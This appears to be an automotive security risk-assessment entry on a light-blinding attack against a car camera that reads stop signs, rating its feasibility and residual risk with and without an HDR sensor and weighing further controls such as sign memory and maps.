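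| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | The camera's picture of the road ahead |
| Damage scenario | The car enters a junction without stopping and hits someone |
| Threat scenario | A light near the sign saturates the pixels that should show it |
| Impact | Severe |
| Feasibility without HDR | High: standard equipment and little expertise, at up to ten metres |
| Initial risk | 5 |
| Control | HDR sensor that collects its range in a single exposure |
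| Evidence for the control | One laser test on a hobbyist camera; calculations that the sensor tolerates 4.5 to 412 times as much light |
| Feasibility with HDR | Medium, if tests on the actual camera confirm the gain |
| Residual risk | 4: a stronger light can still saturate the sign or hide it under stray light |

HDR changes only the feasibility rating, because a collision is just as severe if the attack succeeds. Tests need to support that change. If a light strong enough to defeat the HDR sensor is cheap and easy to use, feasibility remains high and the risk stays at 5.

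Because the light has a short range, software that remembers signs could be another control. With the braking figures used above, a car at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 31 metres to stop, so it must detect the sign well before a light with a ten-metre range takes effect. The software would then still stop the car, unless a bend or a parked lorry hid the sign until the last few metres. A map would be more useful in those cases.

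The standard lets the carmaker avoid a risk, reduce it, share it with another party or retain it. With a residual risk of 4, the carmaker would probably add controls such as a map, a blinding alarm and a lower speed after an alarm. It would need separate entries for pulsed light and projected patterns, because the evidence for HDR in this entry covers only steady light. If it retains some of the risk, it must record why. It would have reason to reopen the entry if a new test showed that an inexpensive lamp can defeat the sensor.
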